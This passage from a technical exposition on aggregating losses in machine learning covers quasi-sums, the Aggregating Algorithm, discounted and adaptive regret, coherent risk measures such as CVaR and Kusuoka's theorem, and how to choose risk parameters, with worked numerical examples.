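To see why, write $x \oplus y$ for the aggregate of two losses. Associativity lets us build every longer aggregate from this operation. A loss of zero has no effect, because $(x \oplus 0) \oplus 0 = x \oplus (0 \oplus 0) = x \oplus 0$, and by monotonicity this is possible only if $x \oplus 0 = x$. We now construct a scale $u$ by setting $u(1) = 1$, $u(1 \oplus 1) = 2$, $u(1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1) = 3$ and so on. By continuity some loss $h$ satisfies $h \oplus h = 1$, so we set $u(h) = \frac12$, and we define finer fractions in the same way. Since grouping makes no difference, a loss worth two units and a loss worth three combine into one worth five. On this scale $\oplus$ is therefore ordinary addition, and continuity extends the scale to the remaining losses. Aczél proved the general theorem in 1948.

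If we also require that doubling every loss doubles the aggregate, only powers $u(x) = x^p$ remain. We can apply several of them to the ten-loss example by reading it as ten rounds, with model A losing 1 in nine rounds and 11 in the tenth, and model B losing 2.2 every time:

| $u(x)$ | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 151.7 | 220 | A |
| $x$ (plain sum) | 20 | 22 | A |
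| $x^2$ | 11.4 | 7.0 | B |
| $x^{10}$ | 11.0 | 2.8 | B |

The third row is the square root of the sum of squares. A convex $u$ gives large losses more influence and a concave one gives them less, so $u$ works like a utility function with the sign reversed. (Dividing the sum by $T$ before applying $u^{-1}$ gives an average instead of a total, known as a quasi-arithmetic mean.)

### What associativity rules out

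*An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm* (Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson, 2024), a preprint of the same work, called all four axioms natural. But the published version says their relevance depends on the context and calls associativity "arguably the most contested axiom".

The proof relies mainly on associativity, which is a strong requirement. Once the learner has reduced a block of rounds to one number, it may not use anything else about them, including how many there were. Even the ordinary mean is not associative. The mean of 1, 1 and 4 is 2, but averaging the last two losses and then averaging the result with the first gives 1.75. The axioms therefore suit totals but exclude most of the averages and tail averages used on fixed datasets. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues list as an open question which axioms would describe the running-total counterparts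 of coherent risk measures.

A quasi-sum also ignores the order of the losses, although none of the axioms requires this directly. A learner that gives recent losses more weight than older ones must use an aggregation that is not associative.

### Running the algorithm on transformed losses

No new algorithm is necessary for quasi-sums. The learner runs the Aggregating Algorithm on the transformed losses $u(\ell)$, and if these are $\eta$-mixable, the usual bound holds for their sum. Applying $u^{-1}$ to both sides gives

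$$Q_u(\text{learner}) \le u^{-1}\Big(u\big(Q_u(\text{expert } i)\big) + \frac{\log n}{\eta}\Big).$$

The regret is now constant only on the scale of $u$. Suppose A and B are the two experts and the transformed losses are mixable at $\eta = 0.5$, so the extra term is 1.39. With $u(x) = x^2$, the learner's aggregate is at most $\sqrt{48.4 + 1.39} = 7.06$, only 0.10 above B's. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, it can be as high as 188, which is 36 above A's. As the best expert's aggregate grows, the gap shrinks for $u(x) = x^2$ and widens for $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$.

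Step 4 of the algorithm now multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-\eta u(\ell)}$. At $\eta = 1$ this factor is $e^{-u(\ell)}$, which Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call the weighting profile. At $\eta = 0.5$ the factors are:

| Loss in the round | $u = \sqrt{x}$ | $u = x$ | $u = x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Squaring penalises a loss of 3 heavily but barely separates a good expert from a slightly better one. After the ten rounds, A would have 73% of the weight under the plain sum, 78% under the square root and almost none under squaring.

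The condition that $u(\ell)$ be mixable is a real restriction, because $u$ can create or destroy mixability. For example, the squared error is mixable, but its square root, the absolute error, is not. Conversely, $u(x) = -\log(1-x)$ turns the absolute error into the log loss, which is mixable.

The squared log loss is not mixable if experts may be arbitrarily confident. Suppose that at $\eta = 0.5$ one expert gives rain a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.999, with equal weights. To stay below the ceiling for rain, the learner must give dry weather a probability of at most 0.0007. Its squared log loss on a dry day is then at least 52.6, above the ceiling of 49.1. With a smaller $\eta$, the learner still exceeds the ceiling when the second expert is more confident. For losses that are not mixable, a weaker bound multiplies the expert's total on the scale of $u$ by a constant above 1,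 provided that constant is finite.

### Experiments with convex and concave aggregation

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues tried five choices of $u$ on daily records from four German weather stations, classifying each day as sunny, cloudy, rainy or unsettled from its air pressure, humidity, temperatures and date. They trained nine standard classifiers on the first 80% of the days and used them as experts on the rest, about 1,700 days per station, with the log loss.

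With $\sqrt{x}$ and the plain sum, the learner had extremely small losses on many days and large losses on some. With $x^2$, it had few large losses but many small ones that were not close to zero. The effect was strongest with $x^{10}$, which removed the tail of large losses but led to many mediocre predictions. The fifth choice, $u(x) = (1-e^{-x})^2 x$, behaved much like $x^2$. It turns the log loss into the focal loss, a popular training loss for object detection.

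One would expect this pattern from the weighting profiles, but the evidence is exploratory. It consists of histograms of the losses, and the learning rate varied with $u$, from 2 for the square root down to 0.001 for $x^{10}$. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues observed that the learning rate had little effect on the histograms, and they note that their settings do not guarantee mixability. They also reject the question of which aggregation did best, because each one defines a different objective.

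Other researchers still sum the losses but change how the learner combines the forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) pools the experts' probabilities with a quasi-arithmetic mean matched to the loss and compares the learner with the best fixed mixture of experts instead of the best single expert.

### Discounting old losses

Discounted regret weights losses by age, whereas quasi-sums weight them by size. It multiplies a loss from $s$ rounds ago by $\beta^s$ for some $\beta$ below 1. At $\beta = 0.9$ the weights add up to at most 10, so discounted regret effectively measures performance over about the last ten rounds.

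The order of the losses now matters. At $\beta = 0.9$, B's discounted total after ten rounds is 14.3. A's total is 10.4 if its loss of 11 came in the first round and 16.5 if it came in the last. Associativity fails because merging the totals of two blocks of rounds requires knowing the length of the later block. Three losses of 1 have a discounted total of 2.71, but aggregating the last two first gives 1.9, and then aggregating the first loss with that result gives 2.8. The other three axioms still hold.

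Chernov and Zhdanov adapt the Aggregating Algorithm so that the learner raises every old weight to the power $\beta$ before each round, which pulls the weights closer together. At $\beta = 0.9$, if one expert has 100 times the weight of another and their losses are equal from then on, the ratio falls to 63 after one round and to 5 after ten. For mixable losses, the discounted regret is again at most $(\log n)/\eta$. The discount may also vary, so a learner that knows the conditions have changed can discount heavily once and then stop discounting.

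Since this works for any mixable loss, one can discount $u(\ell)$ instead of $\ell$, which accounts for both the size and the age of each loss. If $u$ squares the loss and $\beta = 0.9$, A's aggregate is 7.3 even if its loss of 11 came first, and B's is 5.6.

### The worst stretch of time

A learner can have a small total regret and still do badly for a long stretch. Suppose one expert has no loss for 500 rounds and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 500, while a second expert does the reverse. Both end with a total loss of 500. The first expert has more weight until the last round, so the Aggregating Algorithm can follow it almost to the end. Its regret is then nearly 500 on the second half but tiny over all 1,000 rounds.

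Adaptive regret is the largest regret on any interval of consecutive rounds, measured against the best expert for that interval. Strongly adaptive regret takes this maximum separately for each interval length, so short intervals have their own, smaller bound. These criteria violate both monotonicity and associativity, because a loss outside the worst interval may have no effect.

The fixed-share algorithm protects against such stretches by redistributing a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the $n$ experts after every round, so no expert's weight can fall below $\alpha/n$. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\eta = 1$, the second expert overtakes the first about eight rounds after the change. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves that for losses between 0 and 1 and suitable settings, the algorithm's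 regret on every interval of up to $\tau$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\log(e n \tau)}$. For ten experts and 100 rounds this is about 20. The paper treats discounted and adaptive regret as cases of one weighted regret. The weights decay with age for discounted regret, and are 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it for adaptive regret.

Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, prove that a learner's discounted regret is always a weighted sum of its regrets on intervals ending at the last round. For example, with three rounds and $\beta = 0.9$, the discounted regret towards a fixed expert is 0.1 times the regret on the last round, plus 0.09 times the regret on the last two, plus 0.81 times the regret on all three. An algorithm with small regret on every interval therefore has small discounted regret for every $\beta$ at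 once, so the learner does not have to choose $\beta$ by guessing how fast the world is changing. For convex losses, existing strongly adaptive algorithms achieve a discounted regret of order $\sqrt{(\log T)/(1-\beta)}$, and can do so with only about $\log t$ copies of a simple learner at round $t$, each started at a different time.

Discounted regret has uses beyond forecasting. For example, *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) applies it to Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks.

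Dynamic regret keeps the ordinary sum of losses but compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may vary from round to round. A learner with the best possible regret on every interval need not have the best possible dynamic regret, as Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) show in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*. In their counterexample, where the set of allowed decisions is a ball, such a learner's dynamic regret can grow like $T^{3/5}$ even if the comparison sequence moves only a bounded distance in total, although $\sqrt{T}$ is achievable up to logarithms. The result depends on the shape of that set. For a learner that spreads weight over a finite list of experts, good regret on every interval does imply good dynamic regret.

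## The form these objectives share and how to choose among them

The Aggregating Algorithm keeps a weight for every expert, and Group DRO keeps one for every group. We can write most of the objectives for fixed datasets in terms of such weights. The designer must choose which weights to allow and whether to assume the worst or the best of them.

### Weights, penalty and direction

Let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be a model's losses on $n$ units. A unit can be a single example, or a group or source whose losses we have already averaged. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The worst-case form of the objective is

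$$\max_{w \in W} \left\{ \sum_{i} w_i \ell_i - P(w) \right\},$$

where $W$ is the set of allowed weights and $P(w)$ is an optional penalty. The best-case form takes the minimum and adds the penalty. In both, the learner looks for the model that makes the result smallest.

| Objective | Units | Allowed weights | Penalty | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | examples | only $1/n$ each | none | none needed |
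| CVaR at fraction $a$ | examples | at most $1/(an)$ each | none | worst case |
| Tilt, $t > 0$ | examples | any | $\mathrm{KL}/t$ | worst case |
| DRO, f-divergence ball | examples | divergence at most $\rho$ | none | worst case |
| Group DRO | groups | any | none | worst case |
| MDL | sources | any | none | worst case |
| Trimming a fraction $\varepsilon$ | examples | at most $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$ each | none | best case |
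| Tilt, $t < 0$ | examples | any | $\mathrm{KL}/(-t)$ | best case |

The divergences measure how far the weights are from equal. For model A (nine losses of 1 and one of 11) at $t = 0.1$, the opponent puts 23% of the weight on the loss of 11. This raises the weighted average to 3.32, and subtracting the penalty of 0.73 gives the tilted risk of 2.59.

Group DRO and MDL have the same entries because they have the same target. Minimax regret also fits the form. Its units are the distributions on the list, and its penalty is the smallest risk that any model attains on the weighted mixture. In Wasserstein DRO, the opponent can also move the examples, so we must replace the weights with general distributions.

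One can also nest the two directions, for example by filtering outliers before applying DRO. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) filters them with best-case weights. When the objective is a weighted sum, these weights depend only on the order of the losses, so the filter amounts to trimming. The loss in the Cox model of survival times is not such a sum, so the paper updates the weights by gradient steps instead.

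Loss correction for known noise doesn't belong in its own row of the table, because it changes $\ell$ and keeps the ordinary mean. Median-of-means changes the estimator, putting all the weight on the middle block, which is neither the best nor the worst case. Value at risk has the same problem of weighting neither extreme. Li and colleagues approximate value at risk with a tilted criterion that can be closer to it than CVaR is.

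### Means that transform the losses

A quasi-arithmetic mean applies an increasing or decreasing function $u$ to each loss, averages the results and inverts $u$:

$$M_u(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n) = u^{-1}\Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i u(\ell_i) \Big).$$

$M_u$ is a quasi-sum with a division by $n$. When $u$ is increasing, minimising $M_u$ selects the same model as ERM with the loss $u(\ell)$.

Suppose we require translation equivariance, so that adding $c$ to every loss adds $c$ to the result. Then $u(x)$ and $u(x + c)$ must produce the same mean. Two functions produce the same mean only if one is a constant multiple of the other plus a constant, so $u(x+c) = \alpha u(x) + \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may depend on $c$. For smooth $u$, differentiating gives $u'(x + c) = \alpha u'(x)$, so the slope of $u$ is either constant or exponential. A constant slope gives the ordinary mean, and $u(x) =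 e^{tx}$ gives the tilted risk.

Now suppose the losses are positive and we require positive homogeneity instead. If we write each loss as $x = e^y$, multiplying $x$ by a constant shifts $y$, so the same argument applies to $u(e^y)$. This function must be either linear in $y$, which gives $u(x) = \log x$ and the geometric mean, or exponential in $y$, which gives $u(x) = x^p$ and the power means. Only the ordinary mean satisfies both requirements.

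Which requirement matters more depends on the loss. If we measure heights in centimetres instead of metres, squared errors grow by a factor of 10,000, so a tilt tuned in metres is far too strong. For the negative log density of a continuous answer, the same change adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to every example's loss. This does not affect how a tilted objective ranks models, but it can affect how a power mean ranks them. For example, the root mean square is 3.61 for model A and 2.2 for model B, whose losses are all 2.2, so B ranks first. Adding 30 to every loss makes it 32.14 for A and 32.2 for B, so A ranks first. Another weakness of the geometric mean is that a single loss of zero makes it zero.

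Coherent risk measures satisfy both requirements, so apart from the mean they cannot be quasi-arithmetic. Unlike the mean, they do not allow summaries to be merged. Suppose one hospital holds the last two of A's ten records, with losses of 1 and 11, and reports only a score and a record count. If the score is the mean, the hospital reports 6, and counting 6 twice leaves the overall mean at 2.0. If the score is CVaR at fraction 0.2, the hospital reports 11, and counting 11 twice raises the overall CVaR from 6 to 11.

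| Criterion | Multiplying every loss by a constant | Adding a constant to every loss | Merging scores and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | same ranking | same ranking | exact |
| Tilted risk | ranking can change | same ranking | exact |
| Power or geometric mean | same ranking | ranking can change | exact |
| CVaR, chi-square DRO | same ranking | same ranking | not exact |

Some power means can be turned into coherent risk measures. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) start from a criterion $V$ that has every property of a coherent risk measure except translation equivariance, and obtain that property by minimising $\lambda + V(\ell - \lambda)$ over a threshold $\lambda$. If $V$ is a suitable multiple of the root mean square of the positive part, the result is the earlier formula for the worst case over a chi-square ball.

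### Coherent risk measures as upper expectations

In Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability, a worst-case average can be interpreted as a price. Someone's upper expectation of an uncertain loss is the smallest fixed payment they would accept to take it on. If they consider several distributions possible and want the payment to cover the expected loss under each, they must ask for the largest of these expectations. The smallest is their lower expectation, which is the most they would pay to be rid of the loss.

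With the weights that define CVaR at fraction 0.2, model A's lower and upper expectations are 1 and 6, while model B's are both 2.2. The gap between the two expectations measures how much uncertainty about the distribution matters for each model. Trimming uses a lower expectation, and CVaR uses an upper one.

Pelessoni and Vicig (2001) proved in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* that, for bounded losses, the coherent risk measures of finance are the same functions as Walley's upper expectations, apart from sign conventions and interest. They also showed that value at risk can violate a weaker condition, that nobody should accept prices that together guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely events will happen, and each of ten insurance policies pays out 10 for a different event. At fraction 0.2, the value at risk of each policy is 0. An insurer that charges this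 price for all ten collects nothing and always pays 10.

A learner usually has only one sample distribution. Fröhlich and Williamson call the set of distributions behind a risk measure "hallucinated ambiguity", because the designer adds it to express distrust of the sample.

Taking the largest expectation is still a choice. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, consider rules that assess the risk of a loss given a set of scenarios. Suppose that adding a scenario never lowers the assessed risk, and that the assessed risk never exceeds the risk under the worst single scenario. The first condition makes the assessed risk at least as large as the risk under each scenario in the set, so together the conditions force it to equal the largest of these risks. An average over scenarios violates the first condition, because adding a hospital where the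 model does well lowers the average. Fadina and colleagues note that this may be desirable, so anyone who thinks good results at a new hospital should lower the assessed risk has a reason to reject the worst-case rule.

### Kusuoka's theorem

Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that every law-invariant coherent risk measure (one that depends only on the distribution of losses) has the form

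$$\mathcal{R}(\ell) = \sup_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \int \mathrm{CVaR}_a(\ell)\, dm(a),$$

where each $m$ is a way of mixing CVaRs at different fractions. The theorem assumes bounded losses, a mild continuity condition and a population that one can divide into parts of any size.

Under law invariance, if the opponent may use some list of weights, it may also use the same weights in any other order. The most damaging order puts the largest weights on the largest losses, which gives a spectral risk measure and therefore a mixture of CVaRs. If the opponent has several lists to choose from, the risk is the worst case over all of them. Kusuoka also proved that one list is enough exactly when, for any two losses that always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

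The divisibility assumption matters for groups. *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* points out that the representation may not exist on a finite population. Suppose one group makes up 90% of people and another 10%, and the criterion is the small group's risk. This criterion is coherent, and it is law invariant because the two groups cannot exchange unequal risks without changing the distribution. But if the small group's risk is 0 and the large group's is 1, the criterion equals 0, while every mixture of CVaRs is at least the mean, 0.9.

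The theorem also implies that if one model has a lower CVaR than another at every fraction, every law-invariant coherent risk measure ranks it at least as high. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore suggest plotting CVaR against the fraction. If two models' curves don't cross, the designer doesn't need to choose among these criteria to compare them. The curves for models A and B cross at a fraction of five sixths, so the choice matters for them.

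### Grouping risk measures by upper probabilities

When the curves do cross, it helps to look at the risk a criterion assigns to the simplest kind of harm, a loss of 1 for a fraction $q$ of people and 0 for everyone else. Fröhlich and Williamson call this risk $\phi(q)$ the fundamental function. It is the upper probability of an event whose ordinary probability is $q$. For the mean, $\phi(q) = q$. For CVaR, $\phi(q) = \min\{1, q/a\}$, the earlier formula for error rates. For the largest loss, $\phi(q) = 1$ for every positive $q$.

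With the zero-one loss, $\phi$ fully determines the risk, since a classifier with error rate $e$ has a risk of $\phi(e)$. When losses take more than two values, risk measures with the same $\phi$ can differ. For example, $\phi(q) = 2q - q^2$ for both the expected value of the larger of two independent losses and the "Dutch" risk measure, which raises every loss below the mean to the mean before averaging. If losses of 0, 3 and 6 are equally likely, the first measure gives 4.33 and the second gives 4.0.

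Among the coherent risk measures with a given concave $\phi$ that is continuous at zero, the spectral one is always the most pessimistic, and for this $\phi$ the Dutch measure is the least. When losses are non-negative, there is a limit to how far measures with the same $\phi$ can differ, which here is a factor of $4/3$. For CVaR, and for any mixture of the mean with one CVaR, only one law-invariant coherent risk measure has the corresponding $\phi$. Choosing $\phi$ therefore largely determines the risk measure.

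### Experiments with spectral measures

Fröhlich and Williamson tested CVaR at fractions from 0.8 down to 0.2, and mixtures of the mean with CVaR at 0.3. They first compressed images of digits to 50 numbers each, training on 6,000 images and testing on 54,000. Moderate settings reduced the largest reconstruction errors and barely raised the average, while CVaR at 0.2 clearly raised it.

In two other experiments they applied the risk measures to group averages. For digit classification, the training set had 5,000 examples of one digit and progressively fewer of the others, down to 826, while the test set was roughly balanced. The risk measures made accuracy more equal across digits and also raised its average. The higher average is plausible because the test set gave the rare digits more weight than the training set did. For predicting wine quality, they trained on equal numbers of red and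 white wines (1,279 each), but errors were still larger for white wines. The risk measures narrowed this gap but slightly raised the average error.

### Compromise does not settle the choice

Suppose one designer wants the mean and another wants CVaR at 0.2. For a loss of 1 that affects 10% of people, their values of $\phi$ are 0.1 and 0.5. They could compromise by taking the arithmetic mean of the two functions, which gives 0.3 here, or the geometric mean, which gives about 0.22. If they then use the spectral measure for the combined function, model A's risk is 4.0 with the arithmetic mean and 3.24 with the geometric mean. A model with a loss of 3.5 on every example is therefore preferred to A only if they choose the arithmetic mean.

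Fröhlich and Williamson prove that this difficulty is general. For a broad class of methods that combine two risk measures, the combined $\phi$ is a function of the two original ones, and the possible combining functions are essentially as numerous as the possible choices of $\phi$. So no neutral rule can resolve a disagreement about risk aversion or fairness. The designers would first have to agree on a rule, which is the same kind of decision as choosing $\phi$.

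### Setting the parameter from a stated shift

A designer who can say how much the data might change can often calculate the parameter. CVaR at fraction $a$ allows the share of any kind of case to grow by a factor of up to $1/a$. If hard cases make up 10% of the training data and the designer expects at most 15% in use, the factor is 1.5 and $a$ should be two thirds. Models A and B have equal expected risk when hard cases reach 12%, 1.2 times their original share, so they have equal CVaR at $a = 1/1.2$, or five sixths.

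To protect unrecorded groups, the designer can set $a$ to the share of the smallest group that matters. If the groups are recorded, limiting the weights of whole groups is less pessimistic, because the opponent then cannot single out the worst examples within each group.

A tilt is harder to set this way. The two models tie at $t \approx 0.04$, where the opponent puts about 14% of the weight on the loss of 11 and the penalty offsets part of the increase. But a designer who can state a radius $\rho$ for a KL ball doesn't need to choose $t$, because minimising $R_t + \rho/t$ finds it.

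The tails of the losses also limit which objectives can be used. For unbounded losses, the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball is finite only if $e^{t\ell}$ has a finite mean for some positive $t$, which rules out tails much heavier than exponential. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Tailoring to the Tails*, study this connection and construct risk measures whose sensitivity matches the tail of a reference distribution.

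Alternatively, the amount of data can determine the size of the set. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build a separate set of class probabilities for each input. It is a KL ball of radius

$$\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{e(x)},$$

where $e(x)$ counts the training examples near $x$, weighted by similarity, and $\gamma$ is how plausible a distribution must be relative to the best-fitting one. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the radius is 0.03 with 100 similar examples and 1.0 with three.

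The decision rule then takes the expected excess over a CVaR threshold in the worst case over a set derived from this ball. The tail fraction $a$ represents aversion to bad outcomes under a known distribution, and $\gamma$ represents distrust of the estimate. When $\gamma = 1$, the rule reduces to CVaR under the estimated probabilities, and when $a = 1$, it reduces to the worst expected loss over the set. When both are 1, it gives the ordinary prediction.

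### What validation can decide

Another common approach is to train with several parameter values and compare the models on held-out data. The designer needs a criterion to make that comparison, so the comparison cannot determine what to aim for. If the designer compares models A and B by average validation loss, A will score better given enough data, even if the designer trained B with CVaR to avoid a loss of 11.

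Validation works better for choosing how to reach a target that is already fixed. A designer who wants a low CVaR at 0.2 might train at fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and keep the model with the lowest validation CVaR at 0.2. The best training fraction may differ from the target fraction because optimisation is noisy and networks overfit.

When the data distribution shifts, the held-out data must also resemble the future data in the relevant way. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) studies this problem for hyperparameter selection. Two possible responses are to hold out differing parts of the training data, a heuristic from Duchi and Namkoong, and to label the groups in the validation set.

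### Leaving the choice to the user

The person who trains a model may not know how others will use it. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) describe an engineer who trains a model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. A doctor whose patients resemble the training data may want a low average risk, while one in an unfamiliar setting may want protection against the worst case. Their method lets each doctor make this choice after training.

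The criterion is CVaR over the average risks of the training domains, here the hospitals. The doctor could set a weight for every hospital, but Singh and colleagues argue that such weights are hard to interpret and that users might favour the easy domains. The doctor therefore sets only the fraction $a$. The network $h(x, a)$ takes $a$ as an extra input, so it represents a range of models.

If the network is flexible enough, the engineer can train it on the average of the objectives over any distribution of $a$ that covers every value, and the result is optimal for each $a$. A network with limited capacity has to make compromises, and the distribution then determines whose preferences suffer. Singh and colleagues reject the uniform distribution as a default because it expresses a definite belief about users rather than ignorance. Their algorithm instead repeats three steps:

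1. Find the distribution over $a$ for which the averaged gradient is shortest.
2. Move the parameters a small distance against that gradient.
3. Stop when the averaged gradient is close to zero.

The shortest average has a positive inner product with every gradient, so a small enough step against it improves all the objectives. Suppose two objectives have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their equal average is $(1, 0.5)$, and a step against it makes the second objective worse. The shortest average gives the first gradient a weight of 29% and is about $(0.18, 0.71)$, and a small step against it improves both objectives.

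Singh and colleagues bound the user's excess risk by a term of order $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{m}$, with $n$ examples per domain and $m$ sampled preferences, for a fixed distribution over preferences that covers the user's choice. Their proof relies on the aggregation being linear in the domain risks, but CVaR is not linear in them because its weights depend on which risks are largest.

They measured each method by its maximum regret, the largest gap over all user preferences between its aggregated risk and that of a model trained for that preference. The synthetic data came from 250 training domains with linear relationships, some rising and some falling. The real data were 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year for training and those of the next for testing. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

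| Method | Synthetic, first comparison | Synthetic, second comparison | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, average risk | 6.18 | not included | 4.81 |
| Fixed model, worst risk | 2.01 | not included | 0.66 |
| Adjustable model, uniform preferences | not included | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Adjustable model, adaptive preferences | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

On the bicycle data, a fixed model trained for the worst season achieved most of the reduction and did slightly better than the adjustable model with uniform preferences. The adaptive step therefore seems to matter as much as the extra input. The method also assumes that users can name their preferred fraction, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting this preference is a separate problem.

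Users can sometimes postpone the choice without training for many preferences. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. The user picks a mixture of the mean and the CVaR of a cost when generating the output, without changing the pretrained model. Once the CVaR threshold is known, existing sampling methods need only a modified cost.
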